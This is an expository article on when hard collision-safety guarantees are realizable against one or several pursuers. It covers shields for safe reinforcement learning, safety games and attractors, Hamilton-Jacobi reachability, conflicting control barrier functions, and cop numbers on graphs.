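# When safety can be guaranteed against several pursuers, and when it cannot

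## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to be realizable?

Pursuit-evasion is the mathematical study of chases in which one or more pursuers try to catch an agent that tries to stay free. The aim is to determine who succeeds when both sides play as well as they can. The oldest such problem seems to be Rado's lion and man, from the 1930s, according to *Line-of-Sight Pursuit in Monotone and Scallop Polygons* (2015). Combinatorialists now study chases on networks under the name of cops and robbers. Another branch, differential games, deals with players who move continuously through space. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) identifies two basic questions in this branch: which path each side should take, and whether capture is possible under optimal play.

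An engineer also needs to know whether capture is possible before promising that a machine will never collide with anything. A delivery drone that shares its airspace with other aircraft is in the agent's position, and the other aircraft are pursuers if they might fly so as to hit it, whether or not anybody intends that. A hard guarantee covers every behaviour that the engineer's model allows, including unlikely and malicious ones. Such a guarantee is realizable if the agent has a strategy that achieves it, and in many situations no such strategy exists.

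### Shields

Engineers often try to provide a hard safety guarantee with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions while the agent is running. The shield is computed from a model of the surroundings, and control engineers call it a safety filter. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Roderick Bloem and coauthors introduced shields in 2015. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. These agents make mistakes while learning, and training does not guarantee that they stop. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to steer a robot through unknown surroundings. Without a shield, it reached a success rate of 98.1% but still had a collision rate of 1.2%.

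A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the practical trade-off. Pre-shielding is simple when the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and awkward when it does not. A post-shield works with almost any agent, but careless installation can obscure the link between an action and its reward. Engineers build both kinds from the set of states from which the agent can still stay safe forever, so the choice between them does not affect whether a guarantee exists.

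### The safety game

To find that set, the designer models the situation as a safety game. The game has finitely many states, and in a chase each state records everyone's position and whose turn it is. Some states are forbidden, such as those where a pursuer occupies the agent's cell. The two sides take turns to move, play goes on forever, and the agent wins if play never enters a forbidden state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent has a strategy that wins against every behaviour of the pursuer. All other states make up the attractor, from which the pursuer can force play into a forbidden state in finitely many moves. According to *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023), games of this family first appeared in the study of automata and logic and later became important for checking and constructing programs.

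The attractor is usually larger than the set of forbidden states, so a shield has to be computed. A shield that only refused the last step into a forbidden state would often act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never fill up. An open inflow valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. A level of 94 litres is allowed, but opening the valve at that level could add 6 litres and fill the tank before the valve can close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

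A tank at 94 litres whose valve has just opened is in a cornered state. It has violated nothing so far, but no permitted action avoids a violation if the inflow runs at its maximum. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives a starker example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but bound to crash at high speed. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls ensuring a cornered agent's safety "hopeless", and its definition of a shield covers only plays that start in the winning region. Although safety cannot be guaranteed from a cornered state, the agent may still escape if a pursuer makes a mistake or was never really chasing it.

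The algorithm that finds the attractor works backwards from disaster:

1. Mark every forbidden state as lost.
2. Go through the unmarked states. If it is the pursuer's turn, mark the state as lost when at least one move leads to a lost state, since one such move is all the pursuer needs. If it is the agent's turn, mark the state as lost only when every move leads to a lost state, since a single way out is all the agent needs.
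3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass marks nothing new. The marked states are the attractor, and the unmarked ones are the winning region.

Let *F* be the set of forbidden states and *L*ᵢ the set of lost states after *i* passes. Then *L*₀ = *F*, and *L*ᵢ₊₁ consists of *L*ᵢ together with every pursuer state that has some successor in *L*ᵢ and every agent state whose successors all lie in *L*ᵢ. Every pass before the last adds at least one state, so the procedure must end. A careful implementation also keeps a count of the moves still open at each agent state, which makes the total work proportional to the number of states plus the number of moves. Giannetti (2024), in *Games on Graphs* (a short paper, not the book of the same title), states this bound and gives each lost state a rank, the number of the pass that marked it. From a state of rank *i*, the pursuer can force a forbidden state within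 *i* moves, counting both sides' moves.

### A ring of six cells

Suppose one agent and one pursuer move on a ring of six cells. The pursuer moves first, and each player on its turn either stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. The forbidden states are those with both players in the same cell. There are 72 states, because each player can be in any of six cells and it can be either player's turn. Since the ring looks the same from every cell, only the distance between the players matters, and that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

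The twelve states at distance 0 are lost from the outset. The first pass adds the twelve states at distance 1 with the pursuer to move, because the pursuer can step onto the agent. It adds no states with the agent to move, because an agent at distance 1 can step away to distance 2, which is not a lost state. The second pass adds nothing, because every move by a pursuer at distance 2 or 3 leaves the agent to move in a state that is not lost. From distance 2 the pursuer can make the distance 1, 2 or 3, and from distance 3 it can only keep the distance or reduce it to 2. The procedure therefore stops with 24 states in the attractor and 48 in the winning region. The agent is safe exactly when it is at least two cells away at the pursuer's turn.

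| Distance | Pursuer to move | Agent to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1 | lost | safe, but only by stepping away |
| 2 | safe | safe by staying or stepping away |
| 3 | safe | safe whatever the agent does |

The right-hand column of the table is the shield. A pre-shield allows one action at distance 1, two at distance 2, and all three at distance 3. A post-shield uses the same table to correct the agent's choice. If the agent chooses to stay put when the pursuer is at distance 1, the shield substitutes the step away. Neither shield interferes more than necessary. Cano and colleagues state the general principle that a shield built from the whole winning region disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

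If a wall blocks the passage between two neighbouring cells, the ring becomes a corridor with two dead ends. Suppose the agent is in an end cell, the pursuer is beside it, and it is the agent's turn. If the agent stays, the pursuer steps onto it; if the agent steps forward, it runs into the pursuer. Both moves lead to lost states, so the second pass marks this state too. The third pass marks the state in which the agent is in the end cell, the pursuer is two cells away, and it is the pursuer's turn, because the pursuer can then step next to the agent and reach the previous state. Further passes extend the marking along the corridor until it covers all 72 states. The agent survived on the ring because it always had room to retreat, but in the corridor it eventually runs out.

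### Why "no shield exists" can be a theorem

Suppose an engineer trains an agent for a month against a simulated pursuer, and the pursuer keeps catching it. Perhaps no safe strategy exists, or perhaps the training was poor. Success would be equally inconclusive. As Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) point out in *Shielded Analysis* for computer networks under attack, a strategy that survives one adversary may fail against another, and no amount of training shows that a network cannot be defended.

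The attractor does establish it because of determinacy, the property that exactly one side has a winning strategy from each state of a finite, fully observed, turn-based safety game. The proof that Giannetti sets out needs little more than the ranks. In a lost state of rank 5, for example, the pursuer has a move to a state of lower rank if it is the pursuer's turn, and the agent has only moves to states of lower rank if it is the agent's turn. Either way the rank falls, and it cannot fall forever, so play reaches rank 0, a forbidden state. Outside the attractor, the agent always has a move that stays outside, because otherwise the algorithm would have marked the state. For the same reason, the pursuer has no move that leads in, so play stays outside for good.

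If the agent has no winning strategy, then for each strategy it could choose, some pursuer behaviour beats it, but different strategies might require different behaviours. Determinacy strengthens this by guaranteeing a single pursuer strategy that beats every agent strategy. This pursuer strategy depends only on the current state, not on the history of play. When the algorithm places the starting state in the attractor, the engineer therefore has both a proof that no shield can exist for that model and a pursuer strategy that defeats any proposed shield.

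Determinacy means that either the agent can guarantee safety or the pursuer can guarantee capture, and it can fail when both move simultaneously. If the agent hides in one of two rooms while the pursuer, at the same moment, chooses one to search, neither has a guarantee, because any room the agent picks could be searched and any search could miss. Finiteness matters more for the algorithm, which might otherwise never finish, than for determinacy, which also holds for a very large class of infinite turn-based games.

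A positive verdict means only that the defender can keep the system out of the forbidden states. Hsain and Almuhammadi applied the method to a small computer network and four variants of it, and found all five defensible. They then let a defender, restricted to the safe actions, and an attacker learn against each other. In two variants whose solved games had almost the same structure, the defender met the safety requirement throughout, but it kept on average 22.7% of the machines clean in one and 80.7% in the other.

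### Several pursuers as one opponent

With several pursuers, the standard treatment has a single opposing player control all of them. A state then includes the position of every pursuer, and on each turn the opponent chooses a move for each one. The rest of the theory applies unchanged.

A hard guarantee has to hold for every combination of moves the pursuers could make, whether or not they coordinate. Modelling them as a coordinated team ensures that the analysis covers all of these combinations, and it adds none that independent pursuers could not produce by chance. Real drivers and pilots mostly ignore one another, but two motorists who have never met can still block both ends of an alley. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has an example with one opponent that rests on the same reasoning. A drone delivers parcels in a grid world that it shares with a second drone. The model treats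 the second drone as actively trying to collide, so the guarantee holds whatever that drone really does. The shielded agent never violated safety in training, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time that an unshielded agent took.

Real pursuers would not need much coordination to carry out a joint plan. The winning strategy depends only on the current state, so pursuers who can all see the whole board and who agreed on the strategy beforehand can each play their part without communicating during the chase.

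Negative results need careful interpretation when the pursuers are merged into a single opponent. If the merged opponent wins, some combination of moves catches the agent, so safety cannot be guaranteed. But pursuers who act independently might produce that combination only once in a million encounters. Judging whether a low enough risk would be acceptable instead of a guarantee requires a probabilistic model.

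Merging also takes a lot of computation. On the ring, one pursuer gives 72 states, two give 432 and three give 2,592. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of growth in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, when they built one central shield for several learning agents. They had to define the game over joint states and joint actions, since whether a collision happens depends on all the agents together, and the computation needed for the shield rose exponentially with the number of agents. Pairwise guarantees, computed for the agent and one pursuer at a time and then combined, would need less computation, but they miss the case where two pursuers on the same ring come at the agent from both sides.

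### Realizable from where?

Researchers use "realizable" in different senses, which differ largely in how they treat the starting state. The weakest sense requires only that the winning region is not empty, meaning that the agent can stay safe from at least one state. The ring meets this condition and the corridor does not. More often, the designer has a particular starting state in mind and asks whether it lies in the winning region. Hsain and Almuhammadi define their certificate of defensibility this way. Alshiekh and colleagues use nearly the same definition, calling a specification realizable if there is a system whose possible runs from its initial state all satisfy it. In this second sense, whether a guarantee is realizable on the ring depends on where the players start.

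Kim and colleagues set a stricter requirement: a "Proper Shield" must have a safe action available in every state of the system. Before deployment, they treat each possible observation as the opponent's choice and check that the agent has a safe action in response. If the check fails, the engineers have to change the system. They worry that a shield might otherwise search for a safe action at runtime and find none, since a complex environment may have no harmless default such as standing still. They also distinguish realizability from satisfiability, which requires only that some possible run be safe. Safety in the corridor is satisfiable because the pursuer might never move, but that doesn't guarantee safety if the pursuer does move.

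How strict the requirement should be depends on how much control the designer has over the starting state. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield that starts in the winning region always has at least one action available, so for a machine that leaves a known dock in a known state, checking that state is enough if the model is right. The stricter requirement, which covers every listed state, makes sense for the navigation task of Kim and colleagues, where every run had a random starting point and random obstacles. Whether a system meets it, however, depends on which states are listed. The same ring with the same rules fails if the list includes states in which an adjacent pursuer is about to move, but passes if the list includes only states in which the agent is free and has the move.

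### What a guarantee is relative to

Every result of this kind holds for one set of rules, and small changes to the rules can overturn it. If the pursuer on the ring can move up to two cells a turn, the winning region vanishes. Starting from the opposite side, the pursuer closes to distance 1, the agent retreats to distance 2, and the pursuer lands on it. The result also depends on the definition of capture, which in the literature can mean sharing a location, coming within some distance, or having the evader in view. If being one cell apart also counts as capture on the ring, then at the pursuer's turn the agent is safe only in the cell directly opposite.

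Whether a state is safe can depend on who moves next. An agent one cell from the pursuer can be caught if the pursuer moves next, but is safe if the agent does. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the environment moves first in each round, whereas the agent moves first in the game of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that starts a round at distance 1 is therefore unsafe in the first game and safe in the second. Both conventions are legitimate, but a table of safe states is of little use without a note of who moves next.

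A state must also record everything that affects what can happen next. For example, a shield that stores only a car's position cannot distinguish a parked car from a speeding one. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield must store the last two positions to enforce limits on acceleration, the second derivative of position, and in general must store the last *k* positions to enforce limits on the *k*-th derivative.

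A safety guarantee also depends on how well the model matches the world. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game if the environment ever does something the model rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model. That is the right convention for solving the game, but it means that the guarantee lapses as soon as reality departs from the model. A shield also cannot detect whether a camera has classified an object correctly. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe that shields typically require knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, which engineers seldom have. They estimate a range for each unknown transition probability from data and plan for the worst case within that range, so their guarantee holds with high confidence rather than absolutely.

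The theory above assumes that the agent can see the whole state. *Capturing an Evader in Polygonal Environments* (2011) separates the problem of locating the other side, which depends on information, from the problem of catching it, which depends on moves. This distinction is as useful for the agent as for its pursuers. An agent that knows only that the pursuer is in one of several places needs an action that is safe for all of them. There may be no such action, even if the agent could escape whenever it knew which place was the right one. On the ring, an agent that knows the pursuer is next to it but not on which side has no safe action, because staying is fatal in both cases and a step in either direction is fatal if the pursuer is on that side. Computing strategies under partial observation is hard and sometimes undecidable, but designers can still build cautious shields that permit only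 some of the safe actions. The guarantee still holds when the pursuers lack information, because a strategy that beats every sequence of moves also beats the moves of a pursuer who is guessing.

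## Is an agent that is safe against each pursuer safe against all of them?

An agent that is safe against each pursuer is not always safe against all of them. On the ring of six cells, an agent that keeps its distance can evade one pursuer forever, but two pursuers always catch it. The distances from the agent to the nearest pursuer clockwise and to the nearest pursuer anticlockwise add up to six if the pursuers share a cell, and to less if they do not. If both pursuers move on the pursuers' turn, they close in from both sides and cut this sum by two each turn. The agent cannot restore it, because a step away from one pursuer is a step towards the other. The sum falls from six to four to two to zero, so the pursuers catch the agent within three of their turns. A longer ring only delays capture. With a hundred cells, the pursuers need at most fifty turns.

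Suppose both pursuers start in the cell opposite the agent, and the agent has two shields, each correct for one pursuer. One pursuer comes from the left and the other from the right.

| Agent's turn | Gaps | Left pursuer's shield allows | Right pursuer's shield allows | Allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 and 2 | stay, step right | stay, step left | stay |
| second | 1 and 1 | step right | step left | nothing |

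On the second turn, each shield still permits an action, but they permit different ones, so the agent is caught whatever it does. Yet both pairwise analyses class every position up to and including this one as safe.

The agent is in the winning region against each pursuer alone in 204 of the two-pursuer game's 432 states, but it cannot stay safe from both in any of them, so the joint winning region is empty.

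### Where the pairwise guarantee breaks

Let *W*₁ be the set of joint states from which the agent can stay safe from pursuer 1, ignoring pursuer 2. Define *W*₂ likewise, and let *W* be the joint winning region. *W* always lies inside the intersection of *W*₁ and *W*₂, because a strategy that evades both pursuers evades each of them. It may be smaller than the intersection. Suppose the agent has the move in a state that lies in both *W*₁ and *W*₂. Let *A*₁ be the set of actions that keep it in *W*₁ and *A*₂ the set that keep it in *W*₂. Neither set is empty, but they may have no action in common, in which case the state is outside *W*.

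The only possible obstacle is a state in which *A*₁ and *A*₂ share no action, provided that the pursuers move independently and the only forbidden states are those in which some pursuer has caught the agent. No pursuer can force play out of its own pairwise region, by the definition of a winning region. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ share an action in every agent state of the intersection of these regions, the agent can therefore stay there forever, and *W* equals the intersection. If they share none in some state, that state is lost, as is every state from which the pursuers can force play into it. To find these states, the designer has to run the attractor's backward marking again on the joint game. On the ring, the marking eventually covers all 204 states.

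Safe sets combine more easily when the agent can choose between them. *SafeSpace* (2026), which deals with several fallback manoeuvres for one vehicle, starts from the fact that a union of sets in which the vehicle can remain is itself such a set. From any state in the union, the vehicle picks one set it is in and follows that set's strategy. Several pursuers call for an intersection, where the agent must follow all the strategies at once. A similar asymmetry appears in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016), which rebuilds certain sets of doomed states exactly from smaller subsystems. It does not cover the states from which a system cannot avoid a union of targets, and an agent with several pursuers must avoid such a union.

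### The value function for a pair of vehicles

For vehicles that move continuously, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the finite table of states with a value function, which assigns a number to every relative position and heading of two vehicles. Let *x* be the state of vehicle *j* relative to vehicle *i*, changing at the rate *g*(*x*, *u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ), where *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the two vehicles' controls. Let ℓ(*x*) be their current distance minus the separation they must keep. Then *V*(*x*) is the smallest value ℓ reaches from *x* onwards when vehicle *i* steers to maximize that minimum and vehicle *j* steers to minimize it. If *V*(*x*) is positive, vehicle *i* can keep the required separation forever, whatever vehicle *j* does. If *V*(*x*) is negative, vehicle *j* can force a violation.

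Over a finite period, *V* solves a partial differential equation, which Dhinakaran, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *A Hybrid Framework for Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance*, write in essentially this form:

min{ ∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *u*ᵢ of min over *u*ⱼ of ∇*V* · *g*(*x*, *u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ), ℓ(*x*) − *V* } = 0.

*V* equals ℓ at the end of the period, and the computation works backwards from there, as in the marking of lost states. The second term keeps *V* from exceeding the current margin, since the smallest margin from now on cannot be larger than the current one. Where *V* is below the current margin, the first term keeps *V* constant along the path the two vehicles take under best play. Lengthening the period without limit gives the value function for safety at all times.

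The value function also determines how vehicle *i* should steer. Shih and El Ghaoui (2021) explain in *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* that the vehicle may use any control while *V* is positive. When *V* reaches zero, it must immediately apply the control that maximises ∇*V* · *g* against the other vehicle's worst-case response. This rule is a full shield, but only against one other vehicle. With two pursuers there are two value functions, and the optimal control may be a hard left turn under one and a hard right under the other. A single value function for all the vehicles together would resolve the conflict, but it brings back the exponential computation of a joint game.

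### Three vehicles that share the work

Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, found a way to stretch the pairwise guarantee to three vehicles. They observed that a pair is safe as soon as one of its members avoids the other, so it is wasteful for both to do so. They therefore distribute avoidance duties. A variable *û*ᵢⱼ equals 1 if vehicle *i* must apply its optimal control against vehicle *j*, and 0 otherwise. At every moment a mixed integer program, an optimisation over such yes-or-no variables, maximises the total reward Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*û*ᵢⱼ under two rules:

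- In each pair, at most one vehicle avoids the other: *û*ᵢⱼ + *û*ⱼᵢ ≤ 1.
- Each vehicle avoids at most one other, since it can execute only one optimal control at a time: Σⱼ *û*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1.

The rewards *c*ᵢⱼ favour a cycle in which vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, vehicle 2 avoids vehicle 3, and vehicle 3 avoids vehicle 1. Chen and coauthors prove that if these three pairwise values are non-negative at the start, they stay non-negative.

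 They proved it case by case and confirmed it by enumerating every feasible assignment of duties.

The method stops at three vehicles because each vehicle can be assigned to avoid only one other. Three vehicles form three pairs, so every pair can be covered. Four vehicles form six pairs, so if all of them are in conflict at once, two pairs go uncovered. Chen and colleagues state that they can give no hard guarantee beyond three vehicles, and they offer simulations for larger groups. Their simulated vehicles move at constant speed, so they can turn but not stop. In 200 random trials for each group size from three to eight, the method did clearly better than a baseline in which every vehicle avoids whichever other vehicle threatens it most. One baseline run with three vehicles shows how pairwise avoidance can fail. Vehicles 1 and 3 avoided each other, which left no vehicle to keep 2 and 3 apart.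 When vehicles 2 and 3 came close, they began avoiding each other instead, and vehicles 1 and 3 drifted together again. This alternation continued until the vehicles had entered one another's danger zones.

Later extensions handle more vehicles but need stronger assumptions. Dhinakaran and colleagues extend any method for *N* vehicles to *N* + 1, and simulate four. The extra vehicle must never be in conflict with two others at once. When they cannot ensure this, they assume that some vehicle can leave, for instance by changing altitude. Shih and El Ghaoui guarantee safety for any number of vehicles by grouping them into teams whose members start a safe distance apart and then apply the same controls. Each team behaves like one large vehicle, so a method for a few vehicles can keep the teams apart.

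All of these guarantees require cooperation, and a pursuer does not cooperate. An agent with two pursuers must avoid both but can apply only one optimal control at a time, so the argument that protects three cooperating vehicles protects it from only one pursuer. The agent may still be safe, since flying south may work against both pursuers if they approach from the north. But the pairwise values alone cannot certify that it is safe from both.

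### Barrier functions and the empty program

Many engineers use control barrier functions instead, which lead to a simple calculation at each instant. Suppose the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the agent's input and *U* the set of inputs its motors allow. Let *h*(*x*) be a margin that is non-negative on the safe set. It is often based on distance, though *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) uses time to collision. The function *h* is a control barrier function if in every safe state some *u* in *U* satisfies

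∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + γ*h*(*x*) ≥ 0,

where γ is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which the margin changes. The condition lets the margin shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so a positive margin never runs out. Against a pursuer, the designer also subtracts the most that the pursuer's own motion could take from the margin.

The safety filter then solves a quadratic program to find the input in *U* closest to the one the agent wanted. It minimises ‖*u* − *u*_wanted‖², subject to one such condition per pursuer. Each condition is linear in *u*, so a small computer can solve the program many times a second. However, there may be no input in *U* that satisfies all the conditions at once.

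Take an agent in a straight corridor with a pursuer on either side. All three can move at up to 1 metre per second, and γ is 1 per second. Let *a* be the agent's distance from the left pursuer, beyond the separation it must keep, and *b* the same on the right. If *u* is the agent's velocity to the right, the two conditions become

*u* ≥ 1 − *a* and *u* ≤ *b* − 1.

The agent can always satisfy either inequality alone, the left one by running right at full speed and the right one by running left. It can satisfy both only if *a* + *b* ≥ 2. With half a metre on each side, it would have to move both right and left at 0.5 metres per second or faster at the same time. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) calls this a "conflict", where no input satisfies all the inequalities although each can be satisfied on its own.

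As on the ring, only the sum of the gaps matters, and the agent cannot change it by moving. If the sum starts at 3 metres, split evenly, the program is feasible and allows any velocity between −0.5 and 0.5. But the pursuers reduce the sum by 2 metres every second, so the program becomes infeasible after half a second, and they reach the agent a second later. The agent could not have escaped even at the start, when the program still had solutions. A larger γ would only delay the filter's failure.

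A faster agent would not escape in the corridor, because the two conditions contradict each other at any speed. In other cases the conflict arises only from the limit on the input. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives an example with two walls that meet in a corner. In one version the corner is a right angle, and the agent heads straight into it at speed 1 from a distance of 0.25. Its acceleration is limited to 1 forwards or backwards and 1 sideways. By braking and swerving as hard as it can, it can just miss either wall alone. To miss both, it cannot swerve and would have to brake at 2, twice its limit. Even at full braking it needs a distance of 0.5 to stop, so it will crash.

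### When several barriers are compatible

Engineers call barrier conditions compatible if a single input satisfies them all, and there is an exact test for this at any given state. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, write each condition as *c*ᵢ + **d**ᵢ · *u* ≥ 0. The conditions are compatible exactly when every choice of non-negative weights λᵢ that makes Σλᵢ**d**ᵢ zero also makes Σλᵢ*c*ᵢ non-negative. In other words, whenever a weighted sum of the inequalities cancels the agent's input, the inequality that remains must be true. In the corridor, adding the two conditions with equal weights eliminates *u* and leaves *a* + *b* − 2 ≥ 0. The test can include limits on the input as further inequalities if they are linear.

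A designer needs compatibility in every state the agent might reach, so checking one state at a time is not enough. Cohen and colleagues prove compatibility for systems that must keep each of several outputs between fixed lower and upper limits, provided that the inputs can steer the outputs independently. The two limits on an output constrain the input in opposite directions, much as the two pursuers do, but the limits do not move. If the pursuers in the corridor stood still, the requirement would become *a* + *b* ≥ 0, which holds in every safe state. The result does not account for bounds on the input or cover limits that close in.

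Breeden and Panagou do include input bounds. They call two barriers non-interfering if the input directions that help one never hurt the other, expressed as a non-negative dot product between the barriers' gradients with respect to the input. If all pairs are non-interfering and the designer builds each barrier for a suitably smaller set of inputs, the full set always contains an input that satisfies all the conditions. In the corner, this means designing for weaker brakes, so that the agent slows down earlier. This works if the corner is a right angle or wider. In a sharper corner the barriers interfere, so Breeden and Panagou add a third barrier that limits the speed of approach. They also give an algorithm that adds barriers until no conflicting state remains, with a guarantee if it converges. Two pursuers on opposite sides of an agent violate the non-interference condition as badly as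 possible, because the directions that help against one are exactly those that hurt against the other.

Other work takes the barriers as given and either checks that they are compatible or adds a constraint to them. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, sample the safe set on a grid before the system runs. At each sample they compute the margin by which the best input satisfies all the conditions. This margin gives the size of a surrounding cube in which the barriers must also be compatible. They refine the grid wherever the cubes leave gaps. If the algorithm terminates, its result is exact, and it always terminates if the barriers are compatible with some margin. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions*, derive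 one extra constraint that keeps the optimization problem feasible under tight input limits, and demonstrate it on adaptive cruise control.

Conflicts become harder to rule out as the number of vehicles grows. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, consider drones with three inputs each. Ten drones have 30 inputs but 45 pairs to keep apart, so the pairwise conditions can be combined in many ways that cancel every input. Such a combination can produce a contradiction, but does not always do so. Zhong and colleagues add a constraint that steers the drones away from these combinations. In simulation, this made infeasible programs much rarer but did not eliminate them, and the filter still includes slack variables, which permit a violation at a high penalty when no input satisfies every constraint.

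When no control satisfies all of a safety filter's constraints, the filter must still output something, but no choice restores the guarantee. The robots in *Density-Driven Area Coverage for Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2026) stop, which is reasonable when the other machines also try to avoid collisions but useless against a pursuer that keeps approaching. A quadrotor has no equally simple fallback, and *Feasibility and Singularity in High-Order Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) notes that several of its collision constraints may be jointly infeasible even if each is well-behaved alone.

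### Filters built from pairwise guarantees

Despite these failures, designers still build filters from pairwise guarantees because these guarantees can be computed. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows that each of its barriers is valid on its own and then intersects them, leaving open whether they conflict. Two more recent projects address such conflicts directly.

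*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) begins with three simulated air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air. Every pair starts inside its pairwise safe set, and when only two aircraft fly, their filters keep them apart. When all three fly, they come closer than the required separation, although each is trying to avoid the others. This can happen when the aircraft start in what researchers in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability call a "leaky corner", a region inside the intersection of the pairwise safe sets but outside the joint safe set. The example does not quite prove that they started in one, since a joint manoeuvre that the pairwise filters missed might have saved them. According to Choi and colleagues, finding leaky corners without solving the joint problem afresh remains an open problem.

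Their remedy is to keep agents out of situations where conflicts can arise. They use the worst-case value function to compute a conflict range, the distance beyond which a neighbour poses no threat even in the worst case. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, this range is 4,600 feet. They then prove that an agent can avoid all its neighbours if it is pairwise safe from each and at most one of them could threaten it in the worst case. The agent and that neighbour cooperate, and the others keep away, which they can do whatever the agent does. The proof covers only one agent's surroundings, because the neighbours' manoeuvres may interfere with one another. It also assumes that the neighbours are willing to keep away, so it does not guarantee an agent's safety from a second pursuer.

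Choi and colleagues state that their formal guarantees extend only to pairs, and the rest of the method relies on training and tests. The agents learn by trial and error, with a penalty whenever more than one neighbour is within the conflict range and approaching, and a filter corrects each agent's action with respect to its most urgent neighbour. In 25 simulated runs with eight small drones there were no near-collisions, while two rival methods each had them in roughly 9% of the recorded time steps. The air taxis did less well. Where eight routes merged, near-collisions took up 0.021% of the time steps, compared with 0.055% for a policy trained without the filter. Where two busy corridors crossed, the figures were almost the same, at 0.056% with the filter and 0.058% without it.

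In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, Paine, Long and colleagues (2026) have each uncrewed boat treat every other vessel as if it were steering for a collision. The boat computes one barrier condition per vessel and intersects the resulting sets of safe inputs. Against a single opponent, theory guarantees safety if the boat knows the opponent's position and limits and can move at least as fast. Against several, the guarantee depends on whether the intersection contains an input, and Paine and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes empty in practice. They attribute this to boats that start too close together and to wind and currents missing from the model, and they add slack variables. Neither cause is necessary, because in the corridor the intersection becomes empty even though the agent is as fast as its pursuers and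 the model is perfect.

The filter still performed well in 100,000 simulated encounters with up to three other vessels approaching at once. Boats that followed only the maritime collision rules had 34 collisions, and boats with the filter had none. Near misses fell from 929 to 174 with the filter alone and to 13 with the filter and the rules together. On the water, three uncrewed boats also avoided a crewed boat whose driver sometimes ignored the rules and held a straight course. These results are strong evidence that the filter works in traffic where vessels cross paths on their way elsewhere. However, no trial included two vessels working together to trap a third, which the pairwise guarantee does not cover.

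## How many pursuers can trap an agent on a network or in a maze?

One pursuer can trap an agent in a corridor, and two can trap it on a ring of any length. In more complicated layouts, the number depends on how the passages connect. Graph theorists have studied this question for over forty years through a game called Cops and Robbers, in which the cops are the pursuers and the robber is the agent. The players move on a graph, which is a network of vertices (places) and edges (direct links between places). A maze is a graph whose vertices are its cells and whose edges are the openings between neighbouring cells.

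### The rules and the cop number

A game against *k* pursuers goes as follows:

1. The pursuers choose their starting vertices. Several may share one.
2. The agent sees their choice and picks its own starting vertex.
3. The two sides take turns, beginning with the pursuers. On the pursuers' turn, each of them stays put or moves along one edge. The agent then does the same.

The pursuers win if one of them ever occupies the agent's vertex; otherwise the agent wins. Both sides know the network and see everyone's position. Quilliot and, independently, Nowakowski and Winkler studied the game with one pursuer, and Aigner and Fromme were the first to allow more (Bašić, Davies and colleagues, 2025, *Seeing is not believing in limited visibility cops and robbers*). The cop number of a network *G*, written *c*(*G*), is the smallest number of pursuers that can guarantee capture. Every finite network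 has one, since a pursuer on each vertex would leave the agent nowhere safe to start. All the networks below are connected, meaning there is a route between any two vertices.

The agent has a hard guarantee of safety against *k* pursuers exactly when *c*(*G*), the smallest number of pursuers that can always catch it on the network *G*, is greater than *k*. In that case, every placement of the pursuers leaves at least one starting vertex from which the agent can always avoid capture, because otherwise the pursuers could choose that placement and win. The agent chooses its starting vertex after the pursuers are placed, so it can pick a safe one. If *c*(*G*) is at most *k*, the pursuers have a placement from which they can win wherever the agent starts, so no guarantee exists.

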